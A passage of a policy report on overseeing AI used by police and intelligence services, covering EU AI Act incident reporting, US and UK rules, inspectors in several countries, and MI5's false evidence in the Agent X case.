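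The police also lobbied. In May 2022 the European Police Chiefs Convention publicly called for specific exemptions for police forces. The European Clearing Board, an informal group of senior officers that connects national police forces to Europol's Innovation Lab, worked on the governments' position. It does not publish its agendas or minutes. In a document that Statewatch obtained, Europol said the board's work had "triggered important changes in the Council position on the AI Act", including exceptions to the "mandatory publishing" of AI systems that police use or develop.

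This is good evidence of what the police wanted, but weaker evidence that their lobbying caused the result. Lobbyists like to take credit, and interior ministries would probably have asked for similar terms without them. Statewatch itself writes that governments, particularly the French, worked hard to weaken the safeguards. Either way, the final Act gave the police the publication terms they had asked for, and the public could not follow the debate as it happened.

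Statewatch accepts that the police may need to keep the details of particular investigations secret. It argues that the methods available to them should be public, because voters cannot debate techniques they have never heard of. It also points to the United States, where some police have concealed their use of face recognition from defendants, who then could not challenge the match in court. Statewatch openly opposes most of this technology, so it is not a neutral judge of the Act, but its distinction between investigations and methods is sensible.

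A public EU database would show which countries had a given system and which did not. This gives the police a better argument for a restricted section than the claim that criminals would learn their methods. A people smuggler could compare the entries for border-screening tools and choose a crossing where the guards had none. British tribunals accepted the same concern about exposing gaps for weapons. The concern is stronger in Europe because someone who enters one Schengen country can usually travel on to the others without another border check.

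That argument supports hiding where each system is used, but not the system itself. The Commission could publish the name, purpose and status of each police or border system and withhold the countries and deployers. A smuggler would learn very little from such an entry. A traveller would learn that border guards somewhere in the EU use a certain program to score people, though not whether the guards who stopped them had used it. Journalists and members of national parliaments could then ask a particular government whether it uses the program, and the government would have to answer or openly refuse.

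## Reporting AI incidents inside police and security agencies

The EU AI Act requires police to report serious failures of their AI, but lets them leave out facts that could jeopardise a criminal case. It requires nothing from intelligence services. American rules on failures of national security AI were vague even before President Trump withdrew them in June 2026, and Britain has no general duty to report AI incidents. Britain does have a system for reporting surveillance errors confidentially, which could serve as a model, although MI5 kept a serious failure out of it for years.

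### A false match under the EU Act

Suppose that in March 2028 police in an EU country are investigating a robbery. They run a still from a shop's camera through face-matching software, which they bought that year, so the AI Act's high-risk duties apply. The software matches the image to a delivery driver. Officers arrest him and hold him for two days, until his employer's records show he was across the city at the time.

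When software leads police to arrest the wrong driver, the driver knows the arrest was a mistake but may not know that software caused it. The supplier does not normally see searches on police computers. A judge may not know either, because Article 26(10) of the EU AI Act, in Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, requires police to get approval to search recorded footage for someone they already suspect, but not to initially identify a potential suspect from facts directly linked to the crime. The detective who made the arrest will therefore probably be the first person to connect it with the software.

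The detective then has to decide whether this was a serious incident. The two days in a cell count as one only if the software's mistake led, directly or indirectly, to a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights. The other grounds, which are death, serious harm to health or property, and disruption of critical infrastructure, don't apply.

Police can lawfully arrest an innocent person on reasonable suspicion, so a wrongful arrest is not always such a breach. But the Act forbids them to take a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone "based solely on" a match of this kind. If the officers had no other evidence, they broke that rule and should report the incident. If a shop assistant had also picked out the driver's photograph, the arrest may have been lawful, and the police could conclude that they had nothing to report. The software's mistake and the driver's two days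 in custody would be the same in both cases. A supervisor could argue that a false match breaches the separate duty to keep police data accurate, which would make many more cases reportable.

Article 26(5) also contains a duty with a lower threshold, which may cover the second case. If police have reason to think that using a system as instructed may endanger people's rights, they must stop using it and tell the supplier or distributor and the supervisor. This duty can apply even if no one has been unlawfully arrested, though one false match may not convince a force that the product is dangerous.

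If the police recognise a serious incident on 6 March, the Act sets out the following steps.

| When | Who acts | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | Police | Tell the supplier first, then the importer or distributor and the supervisor |
| As soon as a causal link is established or reasonably likely, and by 21 March | Supplier | Report to the supervisor in the country of the arrest |
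| Without delay after reporting | Supplier | Investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault |
| Within seven days of receiving the report | Supervisor | Take appropriate measures |
| On receiving the report | Supervisor | Inform the bodies that protect fundamental rights |
| Immediately | National authorities | Notify the Commission |

The supplier has 15 days to report the incident because nobody died and the case involves only one arrest. It can send an incomplete report first. It must tell the authorities before it changes the software in a way that could hide the cause. If the police cannot reach the supplier, they have to follow the reporting rules themselves.

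The deadline is less clear if the police delay telling the supplier about an incident. In the copy of Article 73 published by the law firm Hannes Snellman, the 15 days start when the provider (the supplier) "or, where applicable, the deployer" (here, the police) becomes aware of the incident. If that always included the police, a force that waited three weeks could put the supplier in breach before the supplier knew about the incident. It makes more sense to count from when the police became aware only if the police have to make the report.

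None of these steps includes the driver, so he may never learn that software picked him out.

### What the police can leave out

The Act keeps "sensitive operational data", whose disclosure could jeopardise criminal proceedings, out of the reporting process. Article 26(5) lets police leave it out when they report an incident to the supplier and the supervisor, and Article 72(2) excludes it from the supplier's monitoring of its product.

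In the driver's case, the real robber is still free, so the exclusion could cover much of what an investigator would want.

| Fact | What it would help to explain | Could police withhold it? |
|---|---|---|
| Software version and match threshold | Whether the force had set the program to accept weak matches | Hardly, if it uses the same settings in every case |
| Number of photographs searched | How many false matches to expect by chance | Hardly |
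| The still from the shop | Whether the image was too dark or blurred | Probably, while the investigation continues |
| The driver's score and the other candidates | Whether he only just passed the threshold, and whether the robber was on the list too | Probably |
| The other evidence against him | Whether officers relied on the software alone | Probably |

The first two facts can partly answer the question. Suppose the software wrongly matches one in a million pairs of different faces, and the force searches 2 million photographs. Each search will produce about two false matches on average, even if the product works as advertised. If the force lowers the threshold so that one pair in 100,000 matches wrongly, the average rises to 20. The supplier could fairly conclude that the force had used a setting unsuited to a database that large.

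But if the settings were reasonable, the supplier needs both pictures to find the cause. The still may have been blurred, the driver's photograph may have been 15 years old, or the software may be worse at telling apart people who look like him. Each cause needs a different remedy. Without the pictures, the supplier and the force can each blame the other, citing poor camera footage or a faulty product.

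Police have a good reason to withhold the pictures from the supplier, a private company that may be abroad, because the footage may show witnesses or reveal whom they suspect next. That reason is much weaker for withholding them from the supervisor, which has a duty of confidentiality. Article 26(10) requires police to record every search in the case file and show the supervisor the record on request, again without sensitive operational data. But the article preserves the supervisor's powers under the data protection law for police, which may let it obtain what the report left out. The supervisor can also demand the supplier's training and testing data, and the source code if other checks have proved insufficient.

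A determined supervisor could therefore probably find the cause. But it would first have to choose this case to investigate, based on a report that might contain little more than a date, a product name and the fact that police had arrested the wrong person.

The exclusion also applies most strongly in the first weeks, when the report is due. Once the robber's trial and any appeal are over, disclosing the still could hardly jeopardise them, so it would arguably no longer be sensitive operational data. But the Act sets no deadline for the police to send the missing facts. They have to keep the software's logs for only six months, unless its purpose or another law requires longer, and a robbery trial can easily last longer than that.

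### If an intelligence service made the match

Now suppose that an intelligence service uses the same software to look for a suspected terrorist. The software identifies the same driver, and the service passes his name to the police, who arrest him. Because the service used the software exclusively for national security, the Act does not apply to the search, and the service does not have to keep logs, tell the supplier or report to the supervisor. The police received only a name, perhaps without learning where it came from, so they have no AI incident of their own to report.

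This can also affect people who have nothing to do with national security. If the service discovers that the software confuses certain faces, the Act does not require it to warn police forces that use the same product. If the police report a fault, though, the supplier may correct every customer's copy, including the service's. Intelligence services can therefore benefit from a reporting system without contributing to it. They have some reason to stay silent, since reporting a fault would reveal to the supplier which product they use and perhaps how they use it. But a security-cleared official could pass on a description of the fault without naming the service.

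### American rules on failures and misuse

The White House's October 2024 framework required agencies to give people who worked with high-impact national security AI a protected internal channel for reporting unsafe, anomalous or prohibited uses. Agencies also had to write procedures for reporting and investigating misuse, and to update their whistleblower protections.

The framework was much less firm about what happened next, listing only tasks that agencies should consider giving to their oversight officials. One was to report misuse to the agency's leaders, to the defence secretary or the Director of National Intelligence where applicable, and to the president's national security adviser "as appropriate". The framework set no deadline for these reports and did not define misuse. An analyst who used face-matching software properly but identified the wrong man had not obviously misused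 it. The framework suggested only that officials document such incidents and record the lessons.

Officials did not have to count failures in the framework's yearly oversight reports, which could have informed Congress and the public. A report could discuss an agency's procedures at length without mentioning that the agency's software had led to a wrongful detention.

NSPM-11, the memorandum that replaced these rules in June 2026, does not mention Congress. It defines "AI incident response" as preparing for, detecting and recovering from degraded performance or data loss in AI systems, but the public text never uses the term again. The term may appear in the classified annex, which was due within 90 days. The definition covers technical malfunctions and attacks, but does not clearly cover a working system that makes a harmful error or an official who uses such a system to follow a personal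 enemy. NSPM-11 also ordered a policy, due by September 2026, that was supposed to contain reporting requirements, which could fill the gap. *EPIC*'s complaint that the memorandum pays "lip service" to civil liberties seems fair on incidents, since the public text requires nobody to report one.

The White House's cybersecurity directive, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), deals with incidents more directly. It sets out the role of the NSA's director as "National Manager" for national security systems. According to Security Buzz's *NSPM-12 Rewires the Governance of America's Most Sensitive Cyber Networks*, the manager had 60 days to recommend new standards for reporting incidents, and an interagency committee then had another 60 days to put them into policy. Those standards should apply if a hacker corrupted a watchlist model, but they probably would not if a model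 that hadn't been hacked confused two travellers.

The National Security Act of 1947 still requires the executive to tell the congressional intelligence committees promptly about illegal intelligence activities and to keep them informed of significant intelligence failures. These general duties would cover a scandal involving AI. They probably would not cover a single false match, or even a hundred if each agency judged its own cases separately.

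Congress has considered a more systematic scheme for the military. In May 2026 a House subcommittee proposed a reporting programme for AI incidents in the Defense Department, which Jacqueline Lyn Brown, a lawyer at the firm Wiley Rein, called "first-of-its-kind" (Brown, in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD*). The text in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* defines an incident as an event in which an AI system does one of four things:

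- it causes unintended operational, safety or security harm;
- it operates outside approved safety, legal or mission limits;
- it materially degrades performance or reliability in real or realistic conditions;
- it behaves in a way that could foreseeably have caused significant harm.

The last item covers near misses, so a false match that a second officer caught in time could count. Reporting near misses is more useful than waiting for a wrongful detention, because they are usually more common and people have less reason to hide them. The draft would also give soldiers, civilian staff and contractors protection from retaliation if they report in good faith.

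A designated official would sort reports into those needing a response across the department, within one programme or only locally. For the first group, the department would have to write a plan to correct the problem and check that any fixes were in place before it kept using the system. From 2027 to 2031, it would send Congress's defence committees a yearly report on the number of incidents, the main trends and its recommendations. The report would be unclassified, with a classified annex if necessary. The draft does not require anyone to publish the report, but the committees could.

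The programme would cover the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, but not the CIA, the FBI or immigration officers. Its definition is also a poor fit for wrongful detention, because it focuses on operations, safety and security and does not mention civil liberties.

The proposal becomes a duty only if Congress enacts it, and lawmakers can change or drop a subcommittee's draft at any stage before then. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October 2026 the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, while the Senate's was still a committee text.

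### Britain's reports of surveillance errors

If British police arrested the driver, they would have no general duty to report the software's mistake as an AI incident. Data protection law requires them to report some personal data breaches to the Information Commissioner, but it defines a breach as a failure of security, such as a leak or a lost laptop, and that does not cover software returning the wrong face.

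Britain has had a much stricter system for surveillance since Parliament passed the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. Police forces and intelligence agencies that intercept messages, obtain phone records or hack devices must report "relevant errors" to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge who oversees these powers. Official codes of practice normally give them ten working days from when their internal process establishes that an error occurred. The report must explain the cause and what the agency will do to prevent a repetition.

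Each year the Commissioner publishes how many errors came to light, how many were serious, and how many people the Commissioner informed. The prime minister can remove passages from the annual report before publication, for example to protect national security. Annual reports have also included short anonymised accounts of errors. In some of these cases, someone had mistyped an internet address or the time of a connection, and police had searched an innocent person's home.

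The Commissioner must tell the victim about an error if it was serious and the public interest favours telling them. A serious error is one that caused the victim significant prejudice or harm, and a breach of human rights is not enough by itself. The Commissioner weighs the effect on the victim against any damage to national security or the fight against serious crime. Before deciding, the Commissioner must ask the agency for its views, but the victim cannot contribute because they don't yet know about the error. If the Commissioner decides to tell the victim, the Commissioner also informs them of any right to take the case to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance.

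If the same rules applied to face matching, the driver would have a good chance of being told about the mistake, because two days in custody is significant harm and police use of face-matching software is not secret. At present, the rules would not usually cover a mistake like this, because a relevant error is a failure to follow legal requirements, such as collecting the wrong person's phone records. If an agency lawfully collects the right records and a model then produces a wrong result from them, the agency may have made no relevant error. Parliament would have to extend the definition to include harmful mistakes in a system's output.

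### MI5's unlawful data retention

The system also depends on agencies admitting their errors. In January 2023, in a case brought by the campaign groups Liberty and Privacy International, the tribunal ruled that between late 2014 and April 2019 MI5 had unlawfully held data obtained under surveillance warrants. The law required MI5 to limit the copying of such data and to delete it once there was no good reason to keep it. MI5 had stored some of it in a computer environment without proper controls for reviewing and deleting it.

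The tribunal found serious failings at the highest levels of MI5, whose leaders should have dealt with the problem urgently. MI5 did not tell the Commissioner until February 2019, more than four years after the unlawful retention began. Until then, it continued to obtain warrants on the understanding that its safeguards worked. The tribunal also criticised the Home Office for not making adequate enquiries despite receiving warning signs from late 2016. The tribunal declared the conduct unlawful but did not quash the warrants.

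The 2016 Act was not in force for the first part of this period, so the case is only a partial test of the present reporting duty. But that duty would not have prevented all of the delay. MI5 described the problem as a compliance "risk". The ten days begin only once an agency has established that there was an error, so an agency that spends two years assessing a risk can argue that they have not started.

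People whose messages stayed on an MI5 server for too long could not complain because they had no way of noticing, whereas the driver knows that the police arrested the wrong person. Many AI failures would be equally invisible to the people affected, such as a model that wrongly puts someone on a list for closer monitoring or keeps learning from data that the agency should have deleted. The published totals do not help, because an agency that conceals an error makes its record look better.

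The system worked better once MI5 reported the problem. The Commissioner sent inspectors and demanded changes, and the home secretary told Parliament in May 2019. Court documents from a separate case brought by Liberty then revealed much more. A report to a supervisor inside MI5 would probably have achieved less, since MI5's own leaders were responsible for the delay. The 2024 American framework had the same weakness. The House draft partly remedies this by protecting contractors and junior staff, who might report a fault that their superiors prefer to call a risk.

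### What confidential reports can teach

A supervisor who receives reports from many agencies can find patterns that no agency could see alone. Suppose 30 police forces each report two false matches in a year. A force would learn little from its own two cases, but the supervisor, with all 60, might notice that 45 involved footage shot at night. If only a fifth of all searches use such footage, those searches are 12 times as likely as the others to produce a reported false match. The supervisor could publish that finding without naming a force, a suspect or a camera, and every force could then check matches from night footage more carefully.

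This works only if the supervisor also knows how many searches the forces made, and how many used night-time footage. Error totals alone are hard to interpret. If reports rise from 60 to 90, the software may have got worse, the police may have used it more, or officers may have become more honest about reporting errors. Britain's totals have the same problem, and a low number from one agency is not necessarily reassuring.

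Categories and anonymised cases are often more useful than totals. Other forces can learn what to avoid from an account of officers who arrested the system's top match without looking at the second, and a supervisor can change the place and the crime without losing the lesson. In a small country with one such case a year, even an altered account might identify the people involved, but the supervisor could delay publication or combine cases from several years. The EU Act does not oblige national supervisors to publish any of this, so perhaps only the police forces and suppliers that already know about the first incidents will learn from them.

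None of this helps the driver unless somebody tells him about the false match. His photograph may still be in the database, and if the robber who resembles him commits another robbery, the software may well match him again. If he knew about the first match, he could ask the police to correct his record, seek compensation, and tell his lawyer about it if he were arrested again. The police may have good reason to keep quiet while they look for the robber. After the trial, they could tell him in one sentence that face-matching software had wrongly identified him, without revealing how it works or who else it had matched.

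## Audits by inspectors and courts with access to secrets

Cleared inspectors work outside an agency but have the security clearance and legal power to examine its secret systems. They can check AI that appears on no public register and tell the public whether the agency uses it lawfully, without revealing how it works. The Netherlands, Britain, Canada and New Zealand all have such inspectors for their intelligence services, and some have begun to review AI. But inspectors depend heavily on agencies to tell them the truth. Between 2022 and 2024, MI5 gave British judges and inspectors a false account of how it had applied its "neither confirm nor deny" (NCND) policy.

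### How a secret audit works

Suppose an intelligence service uses a model to pick out travellers who may be terrorists. To find out how often it picks out innocent people, inspectors first need a legal right to see the model, its data and the files on people it has flagged. According to the *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* (2025) by Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA), NSIRA can see everything that Canada's national security agencies hold, including classified papers and confidential legal advice, apart from Cabinet confidences.

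The inspectors also need clearance and enough technical skill to understand what they see, because a lawyer cannot judge a model by reading it, as they would a warrant. According to Computer Weekly's *Watching the watchers*, the British Investigatory Powers Commissioner takes advice from a panel of six, chaired by Muffy Calder, a computer scientist whose research includes AI. Six advisers seems few for a Commissioner who oversees more than 600 public authorities, though the Commissioner also has inspectors.

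Inspectors usually send the agency a draft so that it can correct mistakes. This is sensible, since an outsider can easily misread a complicated system, but it also gives the agency a chance to persuade the inspectors to drop a true finding.

Inspectors often write a classified and a public version of their final report. NSIRA sends the classified report to ministers and later publishes a summary. The Dutch review committee, the CTIVD, sometimes puts the secret parts in an annex, as it did in *Over het verstrekken van persoonsgegevens aan buitenlandse diensten met een verhoogd risicoprofiel* (2021), a report on sharing personal data with riskier foreign services. In the travellers example, inspectors could publish that the model flagged too many people with common surnames and that the service had corrected the problem, while keeping the model's data secret.

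### The Dutch system

Two bodies oversee the Netherlands' general intelligence service, the AIVD, and its military one, the MIVD. After a minister approves an intrusive operation such as hacking, an independent committee called the TIB decides whether it is lawful. The service cannot go ahead if the TIB refuses. The second body, the CTIVD, checks what the services do during and after the operation.

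The TIB gave 4,445 rulings in 2024 (TIB, 2025). In 2025 it reviewed nearly 100 requests a week and dealt with about 96% of them within a week of the minister's approval, according to its next annual report. It can ask for more information or a presentation, but at that pace it must largely rely on what the services write.

The CTIVD has more time to look at what happened, but for most of its work it can only make recommendations. In AIVD and MIVD's *Aanbieding toezichtsrapport 79 over de inzet van virtuele agenten* (2024), ministers accepted in full only two of its three recommendations on agents who work online. A temporary law that parliament approved in March 2024 gave the CTIVD binding powers over hacking and automated data analysis in investigations of countries with offensive cyber programmes, so it can order a service to stop in those cases.

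The CTIVD began reviewing automated analysis around 2020, when it planned to check a sample of analyses, but the pandemic prevented it from finishing and it could use only provisional findings. The CTIVD (2021) later examined tools that search public sources automatically, and tested them against rules that included requirements for reliable and accurate data.

In June 2026 the CTIVD completed a much broader review of the data that the services analyse. Its *Toezichtrapport over verwerking van bulkdatasets door de AIVD en MIVD* (2026) concerns "bulk datasets", large collections of personal data, which can have millions of rows, about people who are mostly of no interest to the services and never will be. An analyst might use one to find the name behind a phone number, but the services also analyse whole datasets to find unknown threats. The CTIVD warned that AI could make this work more effective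 and more intrusive.

Dutch law is meant to limit the intrusion at each stage. The services must identify bulk datasets, remove what they do not need and decide how many staff may see the rest. Access can be standard, restricted or strictly restricted. A service can keep data it obtained through a special power, such as hacking, for 18 months. After that, it needs a minister's permission to keep the data for up to a year at a time, and the CTIVD can overrule the minister.

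The inspectors found that the law was adequate but that the services were not following it properly:

- Nobody had central control of the datasets, which had spread across more and more departments.
- The services sometimes failed to recognise that a collection was a bulk dataset.
- Departments worked in different ways, some of them unlawful, and did not keep proper track of when they had to review each dataset.
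- In several cases, staff could see restricted or strictly restricted data although they had no authority to do so, or no longer had it.

The second failure could be especially serious for AI. If a service does not recognise a collection as a bulk dataset, it may run a model on the data without applying any of the special limits, and a check of the official list of datasets would not reveal this.

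The CTIVD published these findings without a secret version or annex, which shows that inspectors can tell the public about unlawful access inside an intelligence service without naming the targets of its operations. In a public letter of 1 July, the AIVD and MIVD (2026) responded that they were developing software that would automatically limit each person's access to data to the period for which they had permission, so that nobody would have to remember to remove it.

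The review's main criteria covered purpose, privacy, access, security and how long the services keep data, but not how often an analysis picks out the wrong person. A service could therefore meet all these criteria and still use a model that confuses people with similar names.

Inspectors can also tell parliament when practice has moved beyond what lawmakers expected. In *Filteren uit een ongerichte stroom gegevens*, the CTIVD explained that the services can intercept a stream of data for one investigation and then search it for another. The law allows this, but the CTIVD questioned whether the legislature had foreseen it. Voters can debate this practice without knowing which cables the services tap.

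The TIB expects to merge eventually with the CTIVD into a single National Security Authority. Inspectors could then compare what a service did with what it promised when it asked for permission. But the new authority would sometimes have to criticise operations it had approved itself.

### Britain, Canada and the United States

In Britain, judicial commissioners (senior judges or former judges) already approve warrants, and the Commissioner's inspectors check how the agencies use them, according to a ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 16th December 2025* (2025). The commissioners approve the use of a surveillance power, such as collecting phone records in bulk, but they do not separately approve every model that an agency later runs on the records. A new model may therefore get its first outside check only when an inspector chooses to look at it.

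The present Commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson, has warned that AI could widen the scope of surveillance and make it harder to judge whether an intrusion is proportionate, according to Computer Weekly's *AI in national security raises proportionality and privacy concerns*. In October 2025 he hosted a London meeting of oversight bodies from Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, with technology on the agenda.

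That month NSIRA opened a review of how Canada's security agencies define, use and govern AI. The agencies' tools are fairly new. The Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) planned to start piloting AI in early 2026 to transcribe recordings and translate documents, according to CFJC Today's *How Canadian agencies are embracing AI tools to defend national security* (2026). Inspecting a tool at that stage is useful because the agency can change it before it affects many people.

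NSIRA's annual report summarises the reviews it completed in the previous calendar year, so the results of a review finished in 2026 would normally become public in 2027. NSIRA can also send Parliament a special report when the public interest justifies one, and first did so after a 2024 review of intelligence on Chinese political interference. It cannot order an agency to stop using a model, but its annual report includes the agencies' replies to its recommendations, so an agency that rejects one has to do so publicly.

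New Zealand's inspector-general has moved faster. *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence* (Horsley, 2026), published in June 2026, is an unclassified summary of a review of the country's two intelligence agencies. The first part of the review was a research report on AI rules, likely uses in intelligence and the difficulties of overseeing them, and the second examined what the agencies were using or planning. Dividing a review this way lets an inspector publish the general part even if much of the rest has to stay secret.

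These bodies depend heavily on appointments. In the United States, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) reviews whether counterterrorism programmes respect privacy and civil liberties. The president nominates its five members, who should come from both parties, and the Senate confirms them for six-year terms. The board needs three members to conduct business.

EPIC (2025) reported that in January 2025 the White House dismissed the Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), leaving one part-time Republican, Beth Williams. According to The Record, the board could not open or close projects without a quorum, although staff could continue work the board had already approved. A federal judge ruled in May 2025 that two of the dismissals were illegal, and one of the two members, Travis LeBlanc, welcomed the return of a quorum. The quorum did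 not last, and in 2026 PCLOB's *Events and Press* page named no member except Williams.

The board's staff have kept working without a quorum. In 2026 they published a report that largely approved of a major foreign surveillance programme, and another that criticised the FBI's method of ranking domestic terrorism threats as lacking "rigor and clarity". The board can therefore still produce independent criticism, but until it has a quorum it cannot open an inquiry into a new subject, such as the national security AI rules that President Trump replaced in June 2026. A president who dislikes such an inquiry has no need to forbid it while the board has too few members to open one.

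| Design | Who appoints the overseers | Can they stop a system? | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands: TIB and CTIVD | The government, after the lower house of parliament proposes names | The TIB can block an operation; the CTIVD can stop some cyber operations and end the use of some bulk data | Reports on each review, sometimes with a secret annex |
| Britain: Investigatory Powers Commissioner | The prime minister | Judicial commissioners can refuse a warrant; inspectors can only recommend changes | A yearly report, from which the prime minister can remove passages |
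| Canada: NSIRA | The government, after the prime minister consults party leaders | No | Summaries with the agencies' replies, and occasional special reports |
| United States: PCLOB | The president, with the Senate's approval | No | Unclassified reports, from staff alone if the board has no quorum |

The power to stop a system is valuable in an emergency, but most of these bodies can only stop an operation or the use of a dataset, not the use of an AI model itself. If the TIB refuses a hacking request, the service can still use the same model on data from another source.

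### Police files under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act will bring similar inspections to police and migration authorities. Article 74(8) requires each country to choose a supervisor for high-risk AI in policing, migration, border control and the courts, which can be its data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions of independence. In draft laws of 2025, Spain proposed its data protection agency for biometric systems and border management, while Germany proposed an independent chamber inside the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms and energy.

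When police buy a system, the supplier keeps the technical documentation, which includes the system's design, training data and test results. If police, immigration or asylum authorities build the system themselves, Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the documentation to stay on their premises. The supervisor can demand immediate access or a copy, but only its staff with the right security clearance may read the documentation or any copy.

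This arrangement protects the files from anyone who breaks into the supervisor's computers, at least until the supervisor takes a copy. It also means that the supervisor's staff need clearance to open any file, so a government could weaken inspection just by being slow to vet them.

Supervisors may ask only for data that is strictly necessary to assess the risk or use their powers, and must delete it when they no longer need it. This is good security practice but could make later checks harder. If police promise to retrain a model that performs badly on older photographs, an inspector who returns two years later will want to compare the new test results with the original ones. If the supervisor has deleted its copy, the police might still have one, but the inspector would have to rely on them to produce the right version.

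Article 78 also restricts what supervisors tell each other. A supervisor that receives confidential information from another country must consult the authority that sent it, and the police force concerned, before any disclosure that would jeopardise security. Exchanges between supervisors cannot include sensitive operational data. But authorities can still circulate warnings, so a Dutch supervisor who found a dangerous fault could alert colleagues in Spain.

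Unlike NSIRA, the supervisor can order the police to correct a system that breaks the rules or to stop using it. The arrangement is still untried because the duties for new police systems do not start until December 2027.

### Special advocates and closed hearings

Courts can also examine secrets when someone challenges the government. American judges sometimes read withheld records in private, but then nobody who has seen them argues for the requester. Britain tries to solve this with special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who see the secret evidence and represent the interests of the person excluded from the hearing.

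Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, a judge can allow a closed hearing if disclosing material openly would damage national security. A special advocate can talk to the person excluded from the hearing before reading the closed material. After that, the advocate can discuss the material with them only through a security-cleared request.

Suppose a model links a man to a terrorist group because his phone number appears in the group's messages, and he sues over what followed. His special advocate can question the model's error rate and demand to know who checked its output. But the advocate doesn't know that the man sold the phone a month before the messages were sent, which would refute the evidence against him. The advocate cannot ask him about the phone because the question would reveal which number the service was watching, and the man has no reason to mention the sale because he doesn't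 know the phone matters. A short gist, like the one-sentence summary in the HMRC case, would not help him.

Senior judges Carr, Sharp and Chamberlain (2025) wrote in *HM Attorney General for England and Wales v BBC* that special advocates reduce the unfairness of closed hearings but do not remove it. In that case, the special advocates representing the BBC's interests suspected that MI5's evidence was wrong. The BBC's own witness could have proved it, but the advocates could not discuss MI5's secret answers with him.

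### MI5's false evidence

In June 2020 Daniel De Simone, a BBC journalist, was investigating a violent right-wing extremist known in court as X. MI5's head of communications phoned to persuade him to leave X out of a programme, and told him that X was an MI5 agent. They spoke nine times, sometimes for 40 minutes or more. The officer also departed from the policy of neither confirming nor denying (NCND) for five other people whom De Simone was investigating.

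In January 2022 the Attorney General asked the High Court to stop the BBC from identifying an MI5 agent known as X. The BBC planned to report that X had abused two partners and had used his work for MI5 to terrorise one of them, known as Beth. A senior MI5 officer, "Witness A", said in a written statement that MI5 had neither confirmed nor denied to the BBC journalist Daniel De Simone that X was an agent. This was false, and it mattered because the need to maintain the "neither confirm nor deny" policy was a main reason for hearing part of the case in secret.

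On 13 February the special advocates asked for notes of the calls. The government replied that there were none, and argued that MI5 would have made a record if it had departed from NCND. The judges later pointed out that the lack of notes should have made MI5 less confident of its account. The advocates responded with 11 more questions, including how Witness A could know what somebody else had said on the phone, and whether the people who made the calls could give statements themselves.

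The government answered on 24 February, after the hearing on whether to allow closed evidence and five days before the main hearing. It refused the extra statements as unnecessary and disproportionate. It also claimed that MI5 had no policy of recording all calls with journalists, but MI5 did have one.

De Simone had already told the court that Witness A's account did not match his memory "in various respects". He had notes and a recording, and could probably have settled the matter quickly. But the advocates had put their questions in closed proceedings and could not show him the answers, and he did not learn about the exchange until March 2025.

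The inspectors came closer to the truth but then abandoned it. MI5 gives the Commissioner's office a full list of its authorised agents before each inspection, and inspectors choose which cases to examine. They had never examined X's case before January 2022, when MI5 wrote to them about the BBC's plans. Sampling often misses rare failures. If one file in 1,000 contains a serious failure, inspectors who read 100 files at random have only a 10% chance of finding it.

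In August 2022 the inspectors found a document authorising the head of communications to tell De Simone about X. According to the Commissioner's office (IPCO, 2025), the inspectors concluded that MI5 had told De Simone, and said so in a draft they sent to MI5 in February 2023. MI5 firmly denied it. Leveson asked for records made at the time. MI5 had none that supported its denial, and sent copies of the evidence it had prepared for the High Court. The inspectors then removed the finding, and in their final report of March 2024 they accepted MI5's account.

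So to persuade the inspectors, MI5 used the false evidence it had given the court. The same evidence misled the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, where Beth was suing MI5. In June 2024 the tribunal let MI5 maintain NCND about X, and praised the "extensive lengths" to which it had gone to uphold the policy. MI5's account had now passed three safeguards, all of which had relied on one officer's word about the calls.

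The Commissioner's office had criticised MI5's poor records and its handling of X, and it argues that whether MI5 told the BBC about him was not material to those failings. That is fair, but it doesn't account for a mistake in the final report that inspectors could have caught without MI5's help. According to De Simone, in *MI5 misled watchdog about neo-Nazi spy case*, the report claimed that his witness statement confirmed there had been no disclosure, but the statement had not confirmed this.

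The truth came out because De Simone told MI5 in November 2024 that the BBC would report it. Government lawyers at first stood by all of Witness A's evidence. In December they listened at the BBC to a recording of one of the calls, and in January 2025 MI5 admitted the evidence was false. It still refused to confirm or deny that X was an agent until late May. This was absurd by then, and it meant the government had not formally accepted that De Simone was telling the truth.

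MI5 also investigated itself and commissioned an outside lawyer, Sir Jonathan Jones, to review what had happened. Both inquiries concluded that nobody had deliberately misled the court, but neither had asked De Simone what was said in the calls. The government assured the court that the public version of Jones's report was a fair account of the secret one, and opposed giving the secret version to the special advocates. When the judges read the secret version, they found that the public one had left out the inspectors' original finding.

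That omission shows a risk in every audit that has a secret and a public version. Readers of the public version cannot tell what is missing, so someone independent has to compare the two. In this case the judge and the special advocates did so, but only after the judge had made clear that he would probably order disclosure.

In July 2025 Carr and colleagues held that they could not rely on the two inquiries and called for a new one under the Commissioner. The deputy commissioner, Sir John Goldring, led it. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026) summarises his conclusions, which were much harsher. He found that the officer who spoke to De Simone had known throughout what he had done, that others in MI5 had known too, and that they had let a false account persist. He also found that nobody had properly authorised the disclosure.

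On 3 November 2026 the High Court decided that contempt proceedings against MI5 or its officers would not be in the public interest, but it left open a police investigation, according to The Straits Times' *UK spy agency MI5 will not face contempt case for misleading evidence* (2026). The judges reasoned, among other things, that a fine would take money from fighting terrorism and that the court was poorly placed to test the disputed evidence. The lawyer and commentator Green, in *Spies and judges*, found parts of this unconvincing. He argued that courts regularly fine charities and water companies that could put the money to better use, and that testing evidence is a court's job. Green accepted that a court could not simply adopt Goldring's findings.

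MI5 has apologised, paid Beth compensation and begun reforms, and its leaders have been embarrassed. But an officer tempted to mislead an inspector now knows that MI5 avoided contempt proceedings even after a recording proved its evidence false.

### Whether another design would have caught it

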